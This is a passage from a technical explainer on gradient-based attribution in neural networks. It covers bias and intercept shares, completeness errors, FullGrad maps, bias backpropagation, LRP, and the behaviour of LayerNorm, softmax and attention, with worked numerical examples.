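3. Multiply each feature by its gradient, each stored bias by the gradient at its pre-activation, and each intercept by the gradient at the activation function's output.
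4. Add all the products and compare the total with the logit. The absolute difference is the completeness error.

Computing the intercepts adds little work, since each needs only a short formula and one multiplication. Mehri and colleagues list gradient × input and a variant of the full-gradient method as each taking a constant multiple of the computation in one forward pass. The computation for integrated gradients grows with the number of points along the path, and they used 50. Storing only some layers and recomputing the others can keep the memory for the full-gradient variant proportional to the square root of the number of layers. Each class to be explained needs its own backward pass, because each logit has its own gradients.

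Rounding leaves a small completeness error even in correct code. Near 3, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart and single-precision numbers about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the gap is about 0.016. The error also grows with the number and size of the shares, including those that cancel. If the absolute values of the shares add up to 1,000 and the logit is 10, a single-precision error near 10⁻⁴ is no cause for concern. In bfloat16, the wrong gradient for the intercept in the example would shift the total by only about five times the 0.016 gap. Rounding in a large network could hide a shift that small, so the check is much more informative in double precision.

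Evaluation mode matters because dropout and batch normalisation behave differently during training. Dropout switches units off at random, so a logit from one pass will not match shares from another. Batch normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current batch, so it is no longer a fixed affine map and the derivation does not cover it.

Another common source of error is the gradient that the software stores for a bias parameter. This gradient is the sum of the derivatives from every image in a batch and, in a convolutional layer, from every position in the image. Multiplying it by the bias gives the correct total for a single image but not the share at each position, and for a batch it combines the contributions from different images. Srinivas and Fleuret instead multiply the bias by the gradient at each pre-activation, which gives a separate value for each position.

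Leaving out constants causes larger errors. The example code in *Full Gradients*, a documentation page for the Python library keras_explainable, collects every layer with a stored bias except the logit layer. It omits intercepts, which is harmless in the page's example, the image classifier Xception, because Xception uses ReLU. For the SiLU function above, the same steps would leave out the intercept and the outer bias, and the remaining shares would add up to 4.363, 44% more than the logit.

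Leaving out the constants of batch normalisation can be just as serious. Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. This ruined most of the networks that used batch normalisation, while five of the six that did not use it lost less than 1% of their accuracy. The experiment measured accuracy rather than bias shares, but it supports Srinivas and Fleuret's suspicion that batch normalisation constants matter more than ordinary biases.

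An attribution method can also count the bias share more than once. Sarpong and Commey's formula for FullGrad adds the bias contributions of all layers to each feature's gradient × input, and they state that the results sum to f(x). Read literally, the formula adds the whole bias share once per feature, so the results in the two-input example sum to 3.865. The sum equals the logit only if the bias share is counted once, either as separate entries or divided among the features.

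The picture usually called a FullGrad map also differs from an exact list of shares. Wang and colleagues point out that the practical method drops the biases of fully connected layers and resizes the layer maps to fit the image. Srinivas and Fleuret also take absolute values and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. The numbers in the finished picture no longer add up to the logit, so the check in step 4 has to come before any of this processing.

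### Where the intercepts sit

For a given network and input, the intercepts add up to what remains of the logit after subtracting gradient × input and the stored biases' shares. This total is fixed, but how it divides among the network's operations depends on what the software treats as one operation.

SiLU can be a single function with one intercept, or a sigmoid followed by a multiplication, z × s(z). In the second form, the sigmoid and the product each have an intercept. The tangent plane to a product uv at the current values u₀ and v₀ is v₀u + u₀v − u₀v₀, so the product's intercept is −u₀v₀. At z = 2 this is −2 × 0.881 = −1.762. The sigmoid's intercept is 0.671, and the gradient from the product back to the sigmoid is z = 2, so it contributes 1.342. Together they give −0.420, the intercept of SiLU as one function. In general,

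z[s − zs(1 − s)] − zs = −z²s(1 − s).

After multiplication by the output weight of 2, one version of the two-input example has a single intercept share of −0.840, while the other has shares of 2.683 at the sigmoid and −3.523 at the product. Both versions have the same prediction, gradient and intercept total. But a method that takes absolute values before adding, as FullGrad does, gives 0.840 for the first version and 6.206 for the second. Adding the signed shares within each activation function first would remove this difference.

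A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked about merging batch normalisation into a convolution. This likewise changes the absolute total of the stored biases' shares but not the signed total. Suppose a convolution has a bias of 0.3, and batch normalisation then multiplies the output by 2 and adds −3.9. If the gradient after normalisation is 1, the convolution's bias has a share of 0.6 and the normalisation constant has a share of −3.9. Merging replaces them with a single bias of −3.3, whose share is also −3.3, so the absolute total falls from 4.5 to 3.3. The intercepts stay the same because merging doesn't change the input to any activation function.

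The same reviewer assumed that the method lacks implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. As in ReLU networks, the individual bias shares fail this requirement, but their total, f(x) − ∇f·x, meets it. With smooth activations, the total meets it at every input, because there are no kinks. The intercepts' part of the total can still differ between the two networks, because rewriting a unit can turn part of an intercept into a stored bias, as in the earlier GELU and sigmoid examples.

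### Completeness by definition

Under the general definition of implicit bias in Srinivas and Fleuret, the sum holds automatically. The layer-by-layer derivation is more specific, giving a formula for each unit's intercept and a place to put it. Its sum also holds automatically, because the derivation requires only a slope and a remainder that together reproduce the unit's output. It never uses the fact that σ′(z) is the derivative of σ.

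Any number m can therefore replace the slope. The backward pass then multiplies by m at that unit, and the remainder is σ(z) − mz. In the two-input example, this gives:

| Slope m | x₁ | x₂ | Inner bias | Remainder | Outer bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.091 (the derivative) | 4.363 | −2.182 | 2.182 | −0.840 | −0.5 | 3.023 |
| 0.881 (σ(z)/z) | 3.523 | −1.762 | 1.762 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.023 |
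| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.523 | −0.5 | 3.023 |
| −1 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 7.523 | −0.5 | 3.023 |

All four rows are complete. Armenta uses the slope σ(z)/z, which leaves no remainder, so the sums are exact for any activation function as long as no pre-activation is zero. The last row is absurd because it counts x₁ as evidence against an output that rises when x₁ rises. Completeness doesn't distinguish the rows, so preferring the derivative requires another reason, such as the fact that it describes how the output responds to small changes in the input.

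Srinivas and Fleuret's formal definition of completeness is looser still. Under it, a map is complete if some function φ can recover the output from the map and the input. The reviewer who asked about batch normalisation objected that φ could compute the output from the input alone, which would make every map complete. The published definition rules this out by requiring φ to depend on the map, but it still allows a map that gives the whole logit to the first pixel and zero to all the others. Such a map also passes the stricter test that the shares must sum to the logit.

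A completeness error of zero is evidence that the code is correct only if faulty code could have produced a nonzero error. If a program calculates the intercepts' total by subtracting all the other shares from the logit, the error is zero even when a bias is missing. Calculating each SiLU intercept as −z²s(1 − s) lets a missing bias or a wrong gradient show up in the total. Mehri and colleagues call completeness error a sanity check. They measured it on 100 images, but used 1,000 per data set to test how deleting image regions changes the prediction.

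Grabska-Barwińska tested more directly whether completeness improves explanations. The experiment gradually reduced the biases of a ResNet-50 to zero while training it to reproduce its original outputs. The network recovered more than 99% of its performance, and gradient × activation in every layer added up to the logit without any bias shares. To evaluate the resulting maps, Grabska-Barwińska removed the pixels that a map ranked as least important until the predicted class changed, then compared the result with that from maps of other images.

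Maps that kept the signs of the shares improved in most layers. But maps from the top two layers, which were the best, did not improve, and neither did gradient × input. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. The experiment compares two different networks, and both use ReLU, so it provides no direct evidence about intercepts. It does show that the best maps can fail to improve even when the amount of the logit they account for changes greatly.

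## Passing the bias share on to input features

An exact list of shares has an entry for every feature, every stored bias and every intercept. Most users want something shorter, such as a heat map with one number per pixel or a ranking with one number per word, and these have no entries for biases or intercepts. In the two-input SiLU example, the features have shares of 4.363 and −2.182, and the remaining 0.842 of the output belongs to neither. A two-number explanation can either omit this amount, which leaves it incomplete, or divide it between x₁ and x₂ by some rule.

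Omitting the bias share can hide what determined a prediction. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues note that the gradient part of the predicted class's logit can be negligible or negative, so that only the bias part raises that class above the others. When they kept only the gradient part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 71.5%.

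### D numbers for D + 1 parameters

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a saliency map with one number per feature cannot in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence on the input. Completeness, in their broad sense, requires only that some function can recover the output from the map and the input x. Each linear region of a piecewise linear network has its own weights w and constant b, and a map depends weakly on the input if, within each region, it is a function of that region's w and b alone. The plain gradient meets this condition, but gradient × input does not, because it varies with x within a region.

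The proof compares two counts. With D features, w and b together contain D + 1 numbers, while the map contains only D.

1. Under weak dependence, the map is a function of w and b. It compresses D + 1 numbers into D, so two different pairs, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must produce the same map S.
2. Under completeness, a function φ(S, x) returns the output at every x in the region.
3. Both pairs have the same S, so φ returns the same output for both, and w·x + b = w′·x + b′ throughout the region.
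4. Two such functions can agree throughout a region only if their weights and constants are equal, which contradicts step 1.

The conflict arises even with a single feature. The functions 2x and 2x + 1 both have gradient 2, although their outputs differ by 1. Attributing the whole output, 2x + 1, to the feature satisfies completeness, but the feature's share then varies with x.

Step 1 requires the map to vary continuously with w and b, but the proof doesn't state this assumption. Without it, a map could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. No practical attribution method does this, so the omission is harmless.

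Srinivas and Fleuret extend the result to maps that explain the difference from a baseline. It has exceptions, since b cancels when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, and a ReLU network without biases has no constants to lose. To show what a complete method gives up, they apply integrated gradients to a function of two features. One of the reviewers of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that the function is not continuous, but a continuous one works too:

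f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1).

The gradient is (5, 3) wherever x₁ is above 1, so the output there is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 3.5 to x₁ and 4.5 to x₂ at the point (1.5, 1.5), but 16 and 12 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses within one linear region because the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) runs mostly through the other region, where the gradient is (1, 3).

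Under the theorem, the bias share can be passed on to the features, but the resulting map must vary within a linear region if it is complete. Reporting the total bias share alongside the gradient gives both completeness and constancy within a linear region, using D + 1 numbers instead of D. The full-gradient representation contains many more numbers, one for each feature and one for each bias.

It is also unclear how desirable weak dependence is. The reviewer who objected to the jumps in ReLU attributions doubted that it is desirable at all.

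### Weak dependence without linear regions

A network of GELU or SiLU units generally has no linear regions, so each tangent plane is exact only at a single point. Any map is constant on a single point and would satisfy the definition trivially, so the definition has no direct counterpart in a smooth network.

A substitute definition cannot rely on regions, but it could require the map to depend only on the tangent plane, that is, on the gradient and the plane's height at zero input, with no other access to x. The counting argument still works. At least two different planes must produce the same map, and their heights differ at some x, so the map and x cannot determine the output. However, this definition no longer ensures that nearby inputs have identical explanations. In the SiLU example, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.05 changes its gradient from 4.363 to 4.380. This change is small, but its size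 depends on the curvature, and someone would have to choose a tolerance for a definition based on "nearly constant" maps.

### FullGrad saliency maps

Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless used the full-gradient decomposition to build a visual map, FullGrad. The map relies on the layout of convolutional networks, in which a layer applies each filter at every position of an image to produce one channel, a grid of values. The shares of the filter's bias at these positions also form a grid, which fits over the image.

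FullGrad processes each channel's grid in three steps. It takes absolute values, then rescales them to the range from 0 to 1 with

rescale(a) = (a − min a) / (max a − min a),

and finally enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels from their neighbours. It does the same to gradient × input and adds everything up.

Each step loses some of the information in the decomposition. Taking absolute values removes the difference between evidence for and against the class, and rescaling removes differences in scale between channels. Suppose two channels have the bias shares (0, −4, 2, 0) and (0.01, 0, 0, 0) at the same four positions. After both steps, they become (0, 1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and their sum is (1, 1, 0.5, 0). The first position now looks as important as the second, although its share is 400 times smaller. Enlarging the grid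 from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 pixels repeats each value about 256 times, so even signed, unscaled shares would no longer add up to the logit.

Because every channel has the same maximum after rescaling, a layer's weight in the FullGrad map depends on how many channels it has. Grabska-Barwińska notes that layers with smaller grids usually have more channels, so FullGrad overemphasises low-resolution maps. In VGG-16, for example, 3,072 of the 4,224 convolutional channels have grids of 28 × 28 or smaller for a standard 224 × 224 image. The gradient × input map for the pixels is a very small part of FullGrad's sum.

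Fully connected layers have no positions, so FullGrad leaves out their biases. It also places each convolutional share at the unit's own location, even though the unit may respond to a wide area of the image. The reviewer who questioned weak dependence worried that this makes the explanations less precise. Srinivas and Fleuret describe their saliency map as approximate and acknowledge that no saliency map can have both of their properties. They recommend choosing the processing steps to suit the application because they found that different tests favoured different choices.

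FullGrad extends to smooth activations because every position in a SiLU layer has an intercept as well as a bias share, but the result depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after adding the two. The inner unit in the SiLU example has a bias share of 2.182 and an intercept share of −0.840. Taking absolute values first gives a total of 3.022, while adding first gives 1.342. Srinivas and Fleuret include intercepts in their theory, but they tested the saliency maps on VGG networks, which use ReLU.

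### When a bias has the wrong sign for its input

Keeping the signs would not solve the problem, as the same reviewer showed with a small function:

y = 10 − ReLU(b − x).

While the unit is active, raising x raises y, and raising the inner bias b lowers it. With b = 5 and x = 2, y is 7, and the shares are 2 for x, −5 for b and 10 for the outer constant. If a signed map adds b's share to x's, x gets −3, which makes it seem to lower y even though it raises it. With absolute values, x gets 2 + 5 = 7, which correctly marks it as relevant but doesn't show the direction of its effect.

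Adding the outer constant gives x the whole output of 7. This attribution is complete, and its sign happens to be right. But if the outer constant were 1 instead of 10, the output and x's share would both be −2, although x would affect y exactly as before. The sign of a bias's share shows the direction in which the bias moved the output and gives no information about the feature that receives the share.

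### Bias backpropagation

Wang and colleagues divide the bias share in a way that preserves its total. Their algorithm, bias backpropagation, follows the connections of the network and needs no image-like layout. It first writes each layer, at the current input, as an effective weight matrix plus an effective bias, which in a ReLU network only means setting the rows of inactive units to zero. It then works backwards from the output:

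1. Start with the bias of the last layer.
2. Divide the amount held by each unit among the units that feed into it, using fractions that add up to 1.
3. Add to each of those lower units the share of its own effective bias, which is the bias times the gradient at that unit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole amount has reached the input features.

The algorithm counts each bias once and splits it using fractions that sum to one, so the amounts assigned to the features add up to the network's local constant. It does not specify the fractions, and Wang and colleagues propose three ways to choose them.

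Option 1 treats the bias as a correction. If a unit's effective bias is negative, its positive incoming terms were presumably too large, and they should get most of the bias. If the effective bias is positive, the negative terms should get most of it. Write t_q for the term that lower unit q contributes, which is its value times the effective weight, and b_p for the effective bias of the receiving unit p. The fraction for q is

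α_q = exp(s_q/T) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ/T), with s_q = −sign(b_p)·t_q.

The sum excludes units whose terms are zero, and those units get nothing. A very high temperature T makes the fractions almost equal, and a very low one gives nearly everything to the term with the highest score. Wang and colleagues set T to 1 in their image experiments. Options 2 and 3 instead base the fractions on how much each term contributes to the gradient part.

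They describe the gradient and the bias attribution as two separate, complementary explanations. A user who keeps both has two numbers per feature. The counting argument doesn't apply here, because the gradient and the total of the bias attribution together determine w and b. That total is constant within a linear region, but under option 1 the way it is divided among the features still changes with x, because the terms change with x.

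Wang and colleagues motivate the algorithm with local approximations of smooth networks, but they claim only that it applies to any piecewise linear network. In a talk on the paper, Arshdeep Sekhon gives the effective bias as the stored bias times the slope of the current linear piece. This formula has no intercept term, so it is correct for ReLU and leaky ReLU but not for hard-tanh, whose flat pieces have nonzero intercepts.

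### Bias backpropagation with SiLU

We can fix this by defining the effective bias of a smooth unit as σ′(z)b + b_σ(z), the slope times the stored bias plus the intercept. Steps 1 to 4 then work without further changes, and the total equals the bias share computed earlier. This change extends the published method, so the experiments with piecewise linear networks don't validate it.

For f(x₁, x₂) = 2·SiLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 0.5 at (1, 1), the output bias of −0.5 goes to the only hidden unit. That unit has an effective bias of 1.091 − 0.420 = 0.671. The output weight doubles this to 1.342, so the unit's total bias share is 1.342 − 0.5 = 0.842.

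Its incoming terms are 2.182 from x₁ and −1.091 from x₂. The effective bias is positive, so the scores under option 1 are −2.182 and 1.091. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 0.113 and 2.977, which give fractions of 0.037 and 0.963. x₁ therefore gets 0.031 of the 0.842, and x₂ gets 0.811. An equal split would give each of them 0.421.

Treating the bias as a correction fits this example reasonably well, since x₂ lowers the pre-activation and the bias offsets it. But the sign in the score comes from the unit's own effective bias, while the amount to be divided also includes biases from higher layers. If the output bias were −2, the unit would have −0.658 to divide. Option 1 would still favour x₂ and give it −0.634, even though the unit's positive bias was supposed to compensate for x₂'s negative effect.

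Intercepts make the sign of the effective bias less predictable. A SiLU unit with z = 2 and a stored bias of 0.3 has an effective bias of 0.327 − 0.420 = −0.093, so option 1 favours its positive terms, whereas with ReLU the same stored bias would favour the negative ones. The intercept also varies with z, so even in a smooth network a tiny change in the input can flip the sign and abruptly redirect whatever the unit has received from above.

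The allocation can also jump when an input moves away from zero. At (1, 0), the bias share is 0.863, and x₂ gets none of it because its term is zero. At (1, 0.001), x₂ has the higher of the two scores and gets about 0.78. At (0, 0), the whole output of 0.962 is bias share, but both terms are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. An implementation needs a separate rule for this case, which can arise in an image with black pixels encoded as zero.

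The fractions also depend on how the network is written. With ReLU in place of SiLU, the bias share at (1, 1) is 1.5, and option 1 gives 0.071 to x₁ and 1.429 to x₂. Dividing the hidden unit's weights and bias by 10 and multiplying the output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged:

f = 20·ReLU(0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1) − 0.5.

The terms are now ten times smaller, so their exponentials are closer together and the features get 0.638 and 0.862. Adjusting the temperature could undo the change in this network, but a deep network has many units with different scales, and one temperature cannot work for all of them.

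### Biases in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, the backward method that divides each unit's relevance among the terms of its pre-activation, has to make the same choice within its basic rule. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the rule for a linear layer as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))]·Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of output unit j, zᵢ is the value of input unit i, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Because zⱼ includes the bias bⱼ, the fractions for the inputs do not add up to 1. The missing part, about bⱼ/zⱼ, stays with the bias, which is said to absorb relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the relevances of the input tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads, therefore add up to the logit only if every bias is zero. They suggest setting the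 biases to zero to check the code. This check does not measure how much relevance the biases absorb in the unmodified model.

In the SiLU example, LRP assigns 3.523 to x₁ and −1.762 to x₂ if ε is close to zero and relevance passes unchanged through the activation function, as is usual. The two biases absorb the remaining 1.262.

One simple way to redistribute that relevance is to leave the bias out of the denominator, so that the fractions add up to 1. The terms 2 and −1 then have fractions of 2 and −1, and the features get 6.046 and −3.023. This becomes unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Terms of 2 and −1.99, for instance, would have fractions of 200 and −199. Another is to keep the bias in the denominator but add an equal share of it to each term. The terms 2 and −1 then become 2.5 and −0.5, and the features get 3.779 and −0.756.

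| Treatment of the constants | x₁ | x₂ | Left with constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, separate bias share | 4.363 | −2.182 | 0.842 | 3.023 |
| Tangent, equal split | 4.784 | −1.761 | 0 | 3.023 |
| Tangent, option 1 with T = 1 | 4.394 | −1.371 | 0 | 3.023 |
| Tangent, split by size of gradient × input | 4.924 | −1.901 | 0 | 3.023 |
| LRP, biases absorb relevance | 3.523 | −1.762 | 1.262 | 3.023 |
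| LRP, biases outside the denominator | 6.046 | −3.023 | 0 | 3.023 |
| LRP, biases split equally | 3.779 | −0.756 | 0 | 3.023 |

The fourth row divides 0.842 in proportion to the absolute values of 4.363 and −2.182, so x₁ gets twice as much as x₂. Option 1 gives x₁ about a twenty-sixth as much as x₂. It is defensible to treat the constant either as an addition to the strongest contributions, as the fourth row does, or as a correction to the terms that oppose it, as Option 1 does.

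### Why completeness cannot choose a rule

Every row of the table satisfies completeness, as did every choice of slope in the earlier table for the same example. Completeness is a single equation, so if each pixel of a 224 × 224 image gets one share, 50,175 of the 50,176 shares can be chosen freely. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues make the same point about feature attribution in general. Researchers therefore add further axioms, which Wang and colleagues consider desirable but perhaps not sufficient for a useful explanation.

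A rule can conserve the total and still produce explanations that don't depend on much of the network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. They found that LRP and every other method they tested except DeepLIFT produced explanations that were independent of the parameters of later layers.

Other axioms rule out some of the options. Implementation invariance excludes option 1, because rescaling a hidden unit changes the result. Sensitivity excludes the equal split among features, because it gives part of the bias even to features that have no effect on the output.

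Taken strictly, sensitivity requires a share of zero for any feature that does not affect the output. If a model outputs 5 for every input, all its features must have zero shares, but completeness without a separate bias entry requires the shares to add up to 5, so no rule can satisfy both. The conflict also arises in ordinary models if the method is linear, meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. Adding 5 to a model's output bias must then leave every feature's share unchanged, while completeness requires their total to rise by 5. To keep sensitivity, completeness and linearity, a user has to give the constant its own entry or explain the output's difference from a baseline, in which the constant cancels.

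## Normalisation, products and attention

Transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image classifiers, represent each piece of a text or image, called a token, as a vector. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward layer then processes each token separately. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a standard scale. Besides applying activation functions, a transformer therefore multiplies activations by one another, divides them by one another and exponentiates them. These operations also have intercepts, which can be much larger than GELU's.

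For a function of degree k, Euler's rule gives the intercept directly. Gradient × input adds up to kf, which leaves

f − kf = (1 − k)f.

| Operation (no stored biases) | Degree | Gradient × input | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient of two linear functions | 0 | 0 | f |
| Linear function, ReLU | 1 | f | 0 |
| Product of two linear functions | 2 | 2f | −f |
| Product of three linear functions | 3 | 3f | −2f |

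### Products

Many language models use a feedforward layer called SwiGLU. It computes two linear functions of the same token vector, applies SiLU to one of them and multiplies the result by the other, entry by entry. If SiLU were replaced with ReLU, each entry would be homogeneous of degree 2, so its intercept would be minus its value.

SiLU's intercept adds to the product's. If one entry multiplies SiLU(2) by 3, its value is 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. The product has an intercept of −5.285, and SiLU adds 3 × (−0.420) = −1.260, for a total of −6.545. Gradient × input therefore sums to 11.829, more than twice the entry's value.

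Mehri and colleagues prove that the doubling holds whether or not the factors contain stored biases. If the attributions to the input (gradient × input) and to the stored biases sum exactly to each factor's value, they sum to twice the value of the product. This is because the product rule differentiates one factor at a time while holding the other fixed, and each of the two resulting terms contributes the whole product. For example, x(x + 1) equals 6 at x = 2, but the input's share is 10 and the stored bias's share is 2, for a total of 12.

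SiLU is itself a product, z times the sigmoid of z, but this proposition doesn't apply to it because the sigmoid has an intercept of its own. Mehri and colleagues give SiLU a separate proof in their appendix. Multiplying SiLU's slope by z and collecting terms gives

z·SiLU′(z) = SiLU(z)·(1 + z − SiLU(z)).

This equals SiLU(z) only if SiLU(z) = 0 or SiLU(z) = z. Both conditions hold at z = 0. For any other z, they hold only in the limit, the first as the sigmoid approaches 0 and the second as it approaches 1. Every other case leaves a nonzero remainder, such as the −0.197 at z = 1 in the earlier example. The excess in the proof, SiLU(z)·(z − SiLU(z)), equals z²s(1 − s), which is SiLU's intercept with the sign reversed.

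### Division and LayerNorm

In division, by contrast, gradient × input attributions cancel. The quotient x₁/x₂ is 3 at the point (6, 2), and its gradient is (0.5, −1.5). Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives the numerator 3 and the denominator −3, which sum to 0. Mehri and colleagues prove that this happens for any quotient if gradient × input and stored biases fully account for both its numerator and its denominator.

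The division that matters most in a transformer is in LayerNorm. This layer subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

Here σ² is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm then scales and shifts the result using learned constants. Unlike batch normalisation at test time, LayerNorm computes μ and σ² from the current vector, so it is not a fixed affine map.

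If ε is zero, doubling LayerNorm's input vector doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output doesn't change. LayerNorm without its learned constants is then homogeneous of degree 0, and its intercept is its whole output.

Take the vector (1, 2, 6). Its mean is 3, its variance is 14/3 and its standard deviation is 2.160, so LayerNorm outputs (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). The third output has these shares:

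| | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₃ = 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of y₃ | 0.044 | −0.055 | 0.011 | |
| Gradient × input | 0.044 | −0.110 | 0.066 | 0 |

All of the 1.389 is intercept. The gradients are small because raising x₃ raises both the numerator and the standard deviation that divides it. With a learned scale of 2 and a learned shift of 0.5 applied afterwards, the output is 3.277, of which 2.777 is intercept and 0.5 is an explicit bias.

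Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had already named LayerNorm, together with attention, as a main reason why gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. They show exactly how much survives when ε is not zero. The total of gradient × input before the layer equals the total after it multiplied by

1 − σ²/(σ² + ε) = ε/(σ² + ε).

With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, about two millionths of the total remains in the example. If the variance were as small as ε, half would remain. Mehri and colleagues obtain the same result for each output separately. Gradient × input gives (xᵢ − μ)ε/s³, where s is the denominator, and this goes to zero as ε does. (One line of their proof has ε/s instead of ε/s³, but the next line has the correct power.) RMSNorm, which the Llama language models use, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It also has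 degree 0 when ε is zero.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem when computed exactly, because its shares then add up to the difference from the baseline. In practice, it averages the gradient over a limited number of points, which can miss most of that difference. On the path from the zero vector to (1, 2, 6), almost all of the change in LayerNorm's output happens very close to zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 50 equally spaced points ending at the input, the shares add up to about 0.009 instead of 1.389. Mehri and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of points, the approximation goes to zero as ε does.

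### Normalisation throughout a network

In many transformers, every attention and feedforward layer begins with a normalisation, and the network adds the layer's result B(h) back to its input h. B depends on h only through the normalised vectors, so when ε = 0 it has degree 0, no matter how many products, activation functions or stored biases it contains. Gradient × activation then accounts for h but for none of B(h). If B were LayerNorm alone, the third entry in the example would become 6 + 1.389 = 7.389. The intercept would be 1.389, or 19% of the sum, and the remaining 6 would come from h through the skip connection.

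GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise the final token vector before computing the logits, and no skip connection bypasses this step. The logit therefore has degree 0 in the final token vector, so gradient × activation there sums to zero. The logit's whole value comes from the intercept of this last normalisation and any constants after it. All earlier shares, including those of the input features, stored biases and other intercepts, add up to zero.

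The total for the input features alone need not be zero. Each block adds vectors to the running sum, and each added vector has a share equal to the vector times the gradient at that place. The features' total and these shares sum to zero, so if the shares add up to +20, gradient × input on the initial token vectors adds up to −20, whatever the logit is. Comparing that total with the logit is therefore not a useful test of whether an explanation has found the important tokens.

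### Softmax

An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens. For one token, it turns the scores x₁, …, xₙ into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function

sⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ).

It then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, called values. Softmax has no fixed degree, but its intercept follows from its derivatives. Raising xⱼ changes sⱼ at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and raising any other score xᵢ changes it at the rate −sⱼsᵢ. Gradient × input therefore adds up to sⱼ(xⱼ − m), where m = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ is the average score under the weights, and the intercept is

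sⱼ(1 − xⱼ + m).

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, m is 1.575:

| Score | Weight | Gradient × input | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.283 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.245 | −0.141 | 0.385 |
| 0 | 0.090 | −0.142 | 0.232 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals in the last row are the same for any scores because the weights always add up to 1. Changing the scores cannot alter that sum, so the intercepts account for all of it.

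*AttnLRP* (2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, because LRP's standard rules don't properly cover softmax or products of activations. Its softmax rule, as Arras and colleagues write it out, simplifies to

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ·(R(sᵢ) − sᵢ·Σⱼ R(sⱼ)),

where R(sⱼ) is the relevance that arrives at weight j and R(xᵢ) is the relevance that score i receives. Arras and colleagues prove that this is gradient × input applied to the softmax layer. The rule thus replaces softmax by its tangent and leaves out the intercept. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight in the example and none at the others, the scores get 0.670, −0.245 and 0. These add up to 0.425, and the missing 0.575 is the intercept's share.

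Arras and colleagues defend the loss of relevance by comparing softmax to a linear layer, in which biases absorb relevance. Softmax can have a nonzero output when all its inputs are zero, and one can interpret this as a bias. For example, if three scores are all zero, each weight is one third.

Comparing the intercept to a bias explains why the scores cannot always account for the whole output, but it doesn't justify the amount that the rule leaves out. A stored bias in a linear layer equals the layer's output at zero. With three scores, softmax outputs one third for each at zero, but the intercepts in the example are 0.383, 0.385 and 0.232, because softmax is curved between the current scores and zero. The amount absorbed can also be negative. If one score is 2 and nine others are 0, a relevance of 1 at the largest weight becomes 1.098 at the scores, so the intercept absorbs −0.098.

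### Attention as a whole

Softmax is only one of the nonlinear operations in attention. Each score is a product of two vectors, a query from the token that the layer is updating and a key from the other token, and each softmax weight then multiplies a value. Write q for the scores, v for the values and y for the weighted average. If the layer has no stored biases, scaling all token vectors by t scales the values by t and the scores by t². Differentiating at t = 1 shows that gradient × input adds up to

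y + 2·Cov(q, v),

where Cov is the covariance under the attention weights. The intercept is −2·Cov(q, v). Ali and colleagues derived the same excess under the assumption that the scores and token vectors average to zero under these weights, but the scaling argument doesn't need it. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in general because the scores are computed from the same tokens as the values.

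Take three tokens that each consist of one number, 2, 1 and 0, and let every weight matrix in the layer be 1. When the layer updates the middle token, the scores are again 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 1.575. Gradient × input adds up to 2.424, which leaves an intercept of −0.849. It has three sources:

- the products of weights and values, −1.575
- softmax, 1.151
- the products of queries and keys, −0.424

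The total is about half the size of the output, but two of its three parts are much larger than the total. A picture that summed the absolute values of these parts would show 3.150.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so nothing is left over. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that the resulting attributions depend on the order in which a network multiplies the factors. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ gets the 12. The paper confirms the effect in linear attention, a variant without softmax that multiplies queries, keys and values directly. Gradient × input gives each factor 24 in either order, but it needs an intercept of −48, which is twice the size of the output.

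### Two definitions of completeness

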